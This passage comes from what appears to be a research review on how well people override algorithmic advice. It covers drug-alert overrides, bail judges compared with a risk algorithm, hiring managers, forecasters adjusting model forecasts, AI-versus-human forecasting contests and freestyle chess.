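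The results of such reviews vary widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 63.4% to 100% for drug-allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts.

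Differences between doctors explain little of this variation. Two studies covered the same 36 practices and 1,718 prescribers from 2009 to 2011. Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of 496 overrides of interaction alerts appropriate, while Cho and colleagues judged 29.4% of 289 overrides of kidney alerts appropriate.

The share of overrides judged appropriate depends on the reviewers' criteria as well as the type of alert. Poly and colleagues list another study of outpatients from the same three years, led by Nanji, who also co-wrote the other two. Doctors in that study overrode 60.2% of interaction alerts, almost the same share as in the study by Slight and colleagues, but reviewers judged just 12% of these overrides appropriate, compared with 68.2% in Slight's study. The difference is probably due more to the samples and the criteria than to the doctors.

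Slight and colleagues had judged overrides mainly by the combination of drugs. They then checked the charts to see whether doctors had done what they said they would. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, but doctors did so in only 43. Across all reasons for overriding, doctors followed through on 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. If an override counts as appropriate only when the doctor also follows through, the share of appropriate overrides falls from 68.2% to 43%.

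Experience did not improve follow-through. Based on the published percentages, staff physicians followed through on about 47% of their appropriate overrides, compared with about 75% for the other prescribers. An employer who looked only at the decision to override would have missed this difference.

### Why the override rate is a poor measure of the person

Two doctors with perfect judgment, who override every wrong alert and accept every right one, can have different override rates. If 90% of the first doctor's alerts are wrong and 50% of the second's are, the first will override 90% of alerts and the second 50%.

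In the Seoul emergency department, doctors overrode 86% of alerts for patients with cuts but only 49% for patients with nausea or vomiting. Residents and senior faculty differed much less, at 64% and 56%. Among the kidney alerts, 36% of overrides were appropriate when the prescriber was renewing a drug, compared with 5% when the drug was new. A prescriber who mostly renews drugs would therefore look like a better judge of alerts than one who mostly starts new ones.

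A doctor's override rate can also change while the alerts stay much the same. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors through 2.7 million alerts at a Seoul hospital with the same kind of unobtrusive warnings. The override rate began to rise after a year. The average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and it rose most among doctors who received the most alerts. Fatigue or familiarity, neither of which is a fixed trait, could explain the rise.

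The kidney study compared the 25 most frequent overriders with other prescribers who also received many alerts. The frequent overriders rejected 95.0% of their alerts, and the others rejected 78.9%. Reviewers judged similar shares of these overrides appropriate, 28.4% for the frequent overriders and 31.6% for the others, and chance could easily explain that difference. Combining the override rates with the reviewers' judgments gives a rough estimate of what happened to every 100 alerts.

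| Per 100 kidney alerts | Frequent overriders | Other prescribers |
|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate overrides** | 27 | 25 |
| **Inappropriate overrides** | 68 | 54 |
| **Accepted alerts** | 5 | 21 |

The frequent overriders made about 14 more inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, but only about two more appropriate ones. Whether this reflects poor judgment depends on the accepted alerts, which the reviewers did not examine. If all the accepted alerts were right, frequent overriders rejected 93% of right alerts and the others rejected 72%, while both groups overrode every wrong one, so the others would have been better at telling right alerts from wrong ones. But if the accepted alerts were wrong as often as the overridden ones, neither group did better than choosing at random.

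Reviewing only overrides leaves out every AI error that the doctor failed to catch. It also gives the doctor no credit for accepting a good alert, which is part of the skill.

We also cannot use these studies to rank individual doctors. Slight and colleagues reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. With only eight overrides per prescriber, the standard error of one person's appropriateness rate is about 16 percentage points. Of the 62, 37 had made at least three inappropriate overrides. If all 62 had been equally likely to override inappropriately, we would expect about 31 to have made at least three, so chance may explain most of the differences.

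The one notable difference between groups was by sex. Reviewers judged 76% of female doctors' overrides appropriate, compared with 56% of male doctors'. This may partly reflect their patients, because the criteria always counted the combination of sildenafil (Viagra) and tamsulosin, a prostate drug, as inappropriate, and male doctors may have had more patients who took both.

### Comparing bail judges with an algorithm

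Court records allow a better test because they include the outcomes of many decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. By law, judges could consider only these two kinds of misconduct. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

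A judge may override the algorithm because they want to detain more people, or because they disagree about who is risky. Only the second kind of override tests whether they can predict misconduct better than the algorithm does. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

gap = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

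Both rates count misconduct among released defendants. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm's rate is the one that would have resulted from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm does, but used a different cutoff, would have a gap of zero. The method therefore separates skill from the threshold, as *d′* does, without anyone having to label each recommendation right or wrong.

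Some defendants with low scores stayed in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, and when one judge detained someone, another had usually released people much like them.

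For example, suppose that among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending the line through these two points to a release rate of 100% gives 14%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. The researchers repeated this at many cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate. At the lower risk scores, some judges released nearly everyone, so the line did not have to extend far.

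### How many judges beat the algorithm

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that nearly 70% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. The main findings were the same in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

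The lottery result follows from two figures. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, and an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if judges had released everyone. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, although that estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of around six points.

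The comparison with the lottery is much less reliable than the comparison with the algorithm, because the share of judges who did worse than the lottery varies greatly with the type of misconduct and the estimation method.

| | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| **Main analysis** | 90% | 69% |
| **Only missed court dates** | 76% | 20% |
| **Only new arrests** | 89% | 84% |
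| **Only new arrests for violence** | 94% | 92% |
| **No adjustment for shift and time** | 97% | 41% |
| **Flexible curve instead of a straight line** | 98% | 92% |

Most judges did worse than the algorithm in every version, so we can reasonably conclude that their overrides usually did harm by this measure. The claim that most would have done better to flip a coin is less certain.

A better algorithm is also harder to beat. The court used a simple points system, and 90% of the judges did worse than that system. When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a machine-learning model that used the same inputs, the share who did worse rose to 95%.

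### What the better judges did differently

The researchers divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. The high-skill group included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it could include judges who were probably worse than the algorithm. These judges handled about a fifth of the cases. Their misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's on average, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher. Some of this gap is luck, because the researchers grouped the judges using the same results they then compared.

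The usual information on a résumé would not have identified the better judges. The two groups had similar experience, and neither a law degree nor work as a prosecutor made a clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only significant result among eight judge characteristics, and it was no longer significant once the analysis included all eight. The two groups' override rates did not differ significantly either.

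The groups also treated the algorithm's inputs, such as age and prior arrests, in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions from these inputs alone, which captured the judges' general habits but left out anything else that influenced them in a particular case. Both models produced almost the same misconduct rate, slightly worse than the algorithm's. The high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so the other influences helped the first group and hurt the second.

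The most likely explanation is how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Besides the algorithm's inputs, the report included details of the charge, whether the defendant had a phone number or an address in the state, and any warnings from the officer who prepared it. All the judges could read these details, but only some of the details were useful.

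An out-of-state address did not predict misconduct particularly well. Among otherwise similar defendants, it reduced the chance of release by 9.1 percentage points before low-skill judges and 3.3 points before high-skill judges. An officer's warning, such as one about a threat to a witness, was a better predictor, yet low-skill judges were slightly more likely to release defendants who had one. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, and less on race.

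Low-skill judges may also have been more easily swayed by other people's cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate did not change, though the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

This study is some of the best evidence that good overrides depend on private information and on skill at recognizing which of it matters. It does not show that this skill is specific to working with an algorithm. No judge in the study decided cases without one, so the high-skill judges may have been better at predicting misconduct with or without one.

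Some of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They more often ordered supervision or drug treatment and less often required money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, these judges would have had better results even if they had released the same people as other judges.

### Whether the same judges stayed ahead

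In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues could test whether the same people did well again, which was not possible in most of the laboratory experiments. They split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and compared the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each. Performance in the first half predicted performance in the second. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point worse relative to the algorithm was actually 0.69 points worse on average.

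After correction for noise in the later results, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.64, which suggests that the differences between judges were fairly stable and not just luck. An employer would have to work with the uncorrected results, in which the first half explained only 8% of the variation in the second, a correlation of about 0.28.

The average judge had about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants. A misconduct rate based on 500 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is large next to the average gap of 2.4 points. Angelova and colleagues therefore say their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well each judge performed. They can say with some confidence that about one in ten judges beat the algorithm, but not exactly which ones. A short recruitment test scored the same way would have far less data.

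The stability also applies to one job and one algorithm, so it is not evidence that the judges' skill would transfer to others.

### Hiring managers who overrule a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call center work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could follow the ratings or ignore them. Introducing the test increased new workers' tenure by about 25%, so the ratings contained useful information.

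The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over a higher-rated one who was not hired. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Hiring the yellow applicant over the two remaining greens makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is 33%. The average rate across all the groups of applicants was 22%.

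Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) was associated with 6–7% less time in the job. The association held when comparing managers at the same location with similar applicants.

One possible explanation is that these managers faced unusually weak green applicants. To check, Hoffman and colleagues compared workers hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the manager passed over but hired in a later month. If the managers had chosen well, the exceptions should have stayed longer. Instead, yellow and green applicants passed over for a red one stayed 12–14% longer than the red one did. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

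The records show who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The results still held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often.

In this study, unlike in the bail study, managers who overrode more had worse results. One reason may be that the number of jobs was fixed, so a manager could not make exceptions just by being stricter or more lenient. Every exception meant disagreeing with the test about which applicant was better. A judge's overrides may instead reflect only a preference for releasing more or fewer people.

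The hiring results don't show that some managers were better than others at knowing when to override. Managers who made more exceptions would end up with worse hires even if every manager's exceptions were equally bad. In that case, the firm could limit the number of exceptions instead of looking for managers with better judgment. Hoffman and colleagues suggest such limits but warn that they could demoralize managers and would be a mistake for those who have valuable private information.

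### Chart review or outcomes?

Chart review has an advantage over outcome data because it avoids judging decisions in hindsight. Reviewers can approve an override made for good reasons even if the patient later has a rare reaction.

However, reviewers can consider only what is in the chart. If a doctor overrode an alert because of something the patient said but did not write it down, the override will look careless. Reviewers may also share a mistaken idea of what a good override is. Poly and colleagues report that reviewers agreed very well, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97, where one is perfect agreement and zero is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that the reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong.

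Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues examined, five looked at adverse drug events, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of them. Reviewers' judgments about which overrides were inappropriate therefore seem to have some connection with harm to patients, although this does not show that the reviewers could identify the best doctors.

Usable outcome data is hard to obtain. The judges' results were usable only because the court assigned cases almost at random and different judges released different shares of similar defendants. Hospitals seldom assign patients that way. A kidney specialist sees patients with more severe kidney disease than a family doctor does, and so will have worse outcomes after overriding the same alert. Hoffman and colleagues had to adjust statistically for differences between job applicants, so their results are less secure than those from the bail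 study.

### Goals that the algorithm ignores

People who override an algorithm may be pursuing something it was not designed to predict. A doctor may accept a risk because the patient badly wants to avoid the alternative. A manager may hire someone who will leave early but do unusually good work before then. If so, low scores in these studies would reflect different priorities, not poor judgment.

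Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. The estimate was slightly negative, and the data ruled out all but a tiny benefit. This is good evidence for jobs like these, in which people work alone on a single task, but it would be weaker for jobs in which a manager might care about teamwork or potential for promotion.

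Angelova and colleagues reply that the law gave bail judges only one goal. Judges might have worried more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm barely changed, at 91%. It was at least 74% in every group when they divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. Judges also did not appear to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, because more accurate judges tended to have smaller racial gaps in release.

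These checks rule out many alternative goals, but not all. For example, a judge who released some defendants because they had children at home might do so in all these groups. The judge would be breaking the rules, but would not necessarily be bad at predicting misconduct.

Judges may also want to protect themselves from blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and soon returned to normal afterward, while misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, perhaps because it lowered the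 judge's risk of being blamed for leniency. A court that selected judges by how often they followed the algorithm might therefore favor those most afraid of criticism.

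## Forecasters who adjust or combine model forecasts

Forecasting avoids the bail study's problem of missing outcomes, because the actual outcome usually becomes known whether or not anyone adjusted the forecast. Forecasters may also make hundreds of these judgments a year, and researchers can compare each adjusted forecast with the model forecast it replaced.

### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

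Many companies use software to forecast sales of each product. Employees called demand planners then change the forecasts they disagree with. The software typically extrapolates from past sales, while a planner may have private information, such as news of a promotion next month or a customer about to change suppliers.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies with actual outcomes. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were generally too optimistic.

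An adjustment in the right direction can still make a forecast less accurate if it is too large. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 1,000 units and the planner raises this to 1,200. If the company sells 1,080, the planner was right to expect more but increased the error from 80 units to 120. The change helps only if sales exceed 1,100, the midpoint between the two forecasts. A planner who raises 1,000 to 1,010 on a hunch has roughly an even chance of helping. Large adjustments probably did better because planners seldom make them without a specific reason.

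Optimism also affected how planners used what they knew. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) found in an earlier analysis, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, that planners used good news about demand far less effectively than bad news. However, some of the advantage of downward adjustments could be illusory, because a company that forecasts low sales may stock too little, run out, and record low sales that make the forecast look accurate.

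A company can correct much of this without finding better planners. It could forbid small adjustments, or use software to subtract the planners' usual optimism, as Fildes and colleagues did with statistical models. They mainly compared companies and kinds of adjustment, so they didn't establish whether some planners were consistently better than others. Ranking planners would also require giving them similar products, because someone whose products are often on promotion has more chances to make large, useful adjustments.

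### Scoring a probability

Forecasters of political and economic events usually give probabilities. The most common way to score them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

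The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes an event is 70% likely, saying so gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would give a worse expected score of 0.25.

Suppose a model gives an event a 70% probability and a forecaster raises it to 80%. This improves the score by 0.05 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't, so the adjustment helps on average only if the true probability is above 75%. As with sales, the threshold is the midpoint between the two forecasts.

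It takes many questions to tell whether someone makes good adjustments. Suppose a model forecasts 70% on every question, the true probability is always 80%, and the forecaster correctly raises each forecast to 80%. This improves the Brier score by an average of only 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The forecaster would need about 256 questions for the expected improvement to be twice its standard error. If the model's forecast were 60%, the right adjustment would be 20 points, and about 64 questions would be enough.

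### Forecasters who stay ahead

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in forecasting in the 1980s, when he noticed that respected analysts disagreed deeply about the Cold War. Tetlock later helped lead the winning team in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence services. Each year, the team put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite groups.

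*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two further years, across hundreds of questions on many topics. If their earlier success had been luck, most would have fallen back toward the average the next year. Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that about 70% of superforecasters remained in the top 2% from one year to the next, and that the correlation between forecasters' results in successive years was about 0.65. The equivalent correlation for the bail judges, before correction for noise, was about 0.28.

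Some of this persistence may have come from how the researchers treated the superforecasters, because working in an elite group and having a title to defend could improve anyone's forecasts. Even so, the tournaments are the best evidence in this field that a long record of judgments can identify people who will do well again, although they did not measure skill at correcting a machine.

The difference matters because forecasters can be accurate for several reasons. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used the tournament data to separate three influences on accuracy. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes, for example because the forecaster is tired. Information is how far the forecasts vary with the outcomes. Training forecasters, putting them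 in teams and selecting the most talented all improved accuracy, consistently in part by reducing noise.

A company can also reduce noise easily by averaging several runs of the same model. A forecaster who excels mainly by being consistent may therefore add little if the company's AI is already consistent. The most valuable forecaster to add is one who has information the AI lacks, even though that person might have an unremarkable score when forecasting alone.

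### Forecasters who see a machine's forecast

After those tournaments, IARPA funded a competition to build systems that combined human reasoning with machines' ability to process more data than analysts can absorb (IARPA, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*). *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on one of these systems, SAGE, which 1,085 people used to make forecasts on 398 problems over eight months. SAGE could show them a model's forecast as a starting point. It then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better records, and corrected for overconfidence.

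SAGE was more accurate than a human-only baseline, and skilled forecasters who saw machine forecasts did better than those who saw only historical data. But like the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, these forecasters could have gained just by always moving toward the machine forecasts.

Selecting skilled forecasters may have improved accuracy more than adding machine learning did. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project, says that 100 superforecasters beat hybrid systems that combined machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so the claim needs independent support.

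Asking forecasters whether they like algorithms would be a poor way to select them. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found in two studies of geopolitical forecasting that people's stated preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice. People preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, but neither preference made the advice more persuasive. People responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own view and how confident the adviser was. How researchers measure attitudes to algorithms can also change what they conclude. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that studies of preferences and studies of advice-taking had reached opposite conclusions about how feedback affects these attitudes.

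Professional experience can make people too reluctant to trust algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people who make forecasts for a living relied on an algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A professional may still be right to give an algorithm less weight than a beginner would.

### How much weight a person deserves

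Forecasters don't have to choose between accepting a model's forecast and replacing it, because they can also move partway. This makes overriding a matter of degree. Let *w* be the weight on the human forecast:

combined forecast = *w* × human forecast + (1 − *w*) × model forecast

A weight of zero accepts the model's forecast and a weight of one overrides it completely. The best weight depends on the typical size of the model's error (*S*), the typical size of the human's error (*H*) and the correlation between the two errors (*r*). If neither forecast is consistently too high or too low, the average squared error of the combination is

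*w*²·*H*² + (1 − *w*)²·*S*² + 2·*w*·(1 − *w*)·*r*·*H*·*S*

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that minimizes this error:

*w* = (*S*² − *r*·*H*·*S*) / (*H*² + *S*² − 2·*r*·*H*·*S*)

Suppose the model's typical error is 1.0, the human's is 1.5 and the correlation is 0.5. The human then deserves a weight of 0.25/1.75, or about 14%. The weight falls to zero when the correlation reaches *S*/*H*, which here is 0.67. (Above that, the formula gives a negative weight, but it would be unwise to rely on this unless the errors had been measured very precisely.)

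| Human's typical error (model's is 1.0) | Correlation of errors | Best weight on the human | Error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 31% | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 14% | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 or more | none | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.97 |

A person who is less accurate than the model therefore helps only by making different mistakes. The person in the top row is much less accurate than the one in the bottom row but improves the forecast far more.

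Even when a person's forecast deserves some weight, it is easy to give it too much. In the 14% example, the best combination reduces the typical error by less than 2%. Giving the person more than about 29% of the weight makes the forecast worse than the model's own, and a simple average raises the error to 1.09.

A fixed weight also requires no judgment about individual cases, so it is a baseline that a skilled overseer should beat. Suppose a planner learns that a large customer has gone bankrupt. For that customer's orders, the planner's error might be 0.5 and the model's 2.0. If the errors are uncorrelated, the formula would give the planner a weight of 94%. A planner who overrides the model almost completely in such cases, and otherwise leaves it nearly alone, will do better than one who always gets a weight of 14%. This fits the pattern at the supply-chain companies, where large adjustments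 helped and small ones did harm.

The same arithmetic applies when the AI is the less accurate forecaster. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the consensus of busy prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but still added information to it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting, likewise concludes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can be more useful than a stronger but redundant one.

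Human and AI errors often overlap. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. The errors correlated at 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments and at 0.963 on questions about real-world events, but the second figure is doubtful because there may be a problem with the data. The human forecasts of real-world events had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice what someone would get by always answering 50%, and the AI's were nearly as bad.

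Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing its instructions, for example by telling it to argue against the obvious view. Only one combination of instructions and task produced a negative correlation.

Showing people the AI's forecast can increase the overlap. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI advice improved individuals' accuracy but could harm the accuracy of the crowd. If 50 forecasters move toward the same AI forecast, they share its mistakes, and averaging their forecasts no longer cancels those mistakes out. A company that wants to combine independent opinions should collect them before anyone sees the AI's forecast.

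### AI forecasters against the best people in late 2026

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The clearest evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs matches between AI programs (bots) and a team of ten expert forecasters (Pros). Both sides answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. A score of zero means the two sides tied, and a negative score means the Pros won.

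| Season | Score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. But when Metaculus ranked people and bots together, human pros still took the top four places. They took six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

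These matches are too short to rank the Pros against one another. In the spring, Metaculus scored them on up to 99 questions each, and their average scores ranged from 18.6 to 25.3. Those averages had a standard deviation of 1.9, while the standard error of each was at least 3. Some of that uncertainty is shared because the Pros answered the same questions, but an employer still couldn't be confident that the top Pro was better than the fifth.

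ForecastBench is a test that scores AI systems against superforecasters. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. A system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters still led the best AI on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 50 matches a coin flip and 100 is perfect.

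However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems are answering newer questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked individually and under time pressure, so Good Judgment argues that their results understate what they can do in teams.

ForecastBench also provides an indirect test of adjustment, because forecasters could start from a market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten the price they were given, and 442 did worse. The superforecasters' median and Cassi AI's system came closest to beating it. Even excellent forecasters therefore found it hard to improve on a good forecast they had been given.

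Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI also won an open contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time in September. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized systems are only about six months ahead of general models such as ChatGPT and Claude, so an ordinary office may soon have access to forecasts this good.

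### Can people still improve the best systems?

Two equally accurate forecasters can do better by averaging their forecasts whenever they disagree. The Brier score of the average forecast is better than the average of their two scores by a quarter of the squared difference between their forecasts. For example, if an AI says 60% and a person says 80%, averaging improves the score by 0.2²/4 = 0.01, however the question resolves. In the spring match, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two teams made different forecasts. Combining their forecasts would probably have beaten either team alone.

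But this supports averaging in an independent opinion, not letting a person adjust the AI's forecast. In an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI models became 17–28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts did even better. Those models were much weaker than today's, but the result suggests that a forecaster who sees another's answer may use it less well than a formula would.

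The company also has to compare the person with a second AI, which is cheaper and may be just as accurate. A person is worth paying for only if they disagree with the first AI in more useful ways than another good AI would. Adding more forecasters doesn't always help. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the team of the ten best bots. On some questions, people and AI make the same mistake, and averaging their forecasts can't correct it. For example, Alexander reports that earlier in the summer, top human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that in 2026 AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics.

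In Ming's pilot study, 42 people used AI to forecast. The nine who questioned the AI and developed its reasoning had an average Brier score of 3.8 (multiplied by 100; lower is better). The four AI models alone averaged 5.5, and the best two scored 4.6. Another nine people, who used the AI to check a guess they had already made, scored 31.7, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The remaining 24 mostly adopted the AI's answers and scored 10.4.

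There are several reasons for caution in treating this as strong evidence that a minority can improve on an AI. Ming sorted people after the event, based on how they had worked. They worked in teams of three, so the nine successful forecasters may have come from as few as three teams, and each team answered only ten questions. People who mostly copied the AI had nearly twice its error, which suggests that the AI's solo score was not a fair measure of the answers they received. The successful group also did not beat the prediction market, which scored 3.5.

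People may still have an advantage on unusual questions, such as conditional questions, which ask how likely something is if something else happens first. An example is how a change in the law would affect crime. Researchers who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but they expected it to improve gradually.

Some of the advantages people still have are more mundane. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, notes that people can read some web pages that AI agents cannot. Someone who checks such a page knows something the AI doesn't and has good reason to override it, but only until the company fixes the problem. The AI can already do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week, and in one case it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks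 the question now is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need, a question chess players faced much earlier.

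## Freestyle chess

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves. In 1998, a year after losing to a computer, world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult an engine during the game. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without engines a month earlier. He attributes the draw to the engines nullifying his advantage in calculating tactics.

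Freestyle chess allows any kind of help. People can enter alone or in teams and consult grandmasters, databases and any number of engines, or they can let an engine play by itself. A person who plays with an engine but has the final say is called a centaur. On every move, a centaur decides whether to accept or override the engine's recommendation. Engines playing alone enter the same tournaments, so their results show how well a centaur might have done by accepting every recommendation.

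### The amateurs who won in 2005

The best-known freestyle event is the first PAL/CSS tournament, held online in 2005. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen below 1400, which are ordinary ratings for club players. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2500. In the final, the amateurs beat a grandmaster who also used engines and worked with another very strong player.

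Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. If he is right, an employer should care much more about how people work with an AI than about their solo skill.

Reports from the time support part of this account by showing that the amateurs played very well. The final was close, with one win and three draws, but ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) shows that they had already scored 6 out of 7 in the qualifier and 6.5 out of 8 in the main tournament, a full point ahead of everyone else each time.

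The evidence that human guidance beat raw computing power is weaker, because the chess supercomputer Hydra failed to reach the quarter-finals both with and without human help. A 16-processor version playing alone scored 3.5 out of 8, and a 32-processor version with human help scored 4. Hydra's operators blamed software they had installed two days before the event.

Retellings also tend to leave out that these chess amateurs had a lot of experience playing with engines. Stephen, a statistician, said his main qualification was having played over 10,000 engine games on the tournament's server. He and Cramton had prepared their first 17 moves of the final's decisive game and had tested the opening in hundreds of engine games.

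### How strong centaurs used their engines

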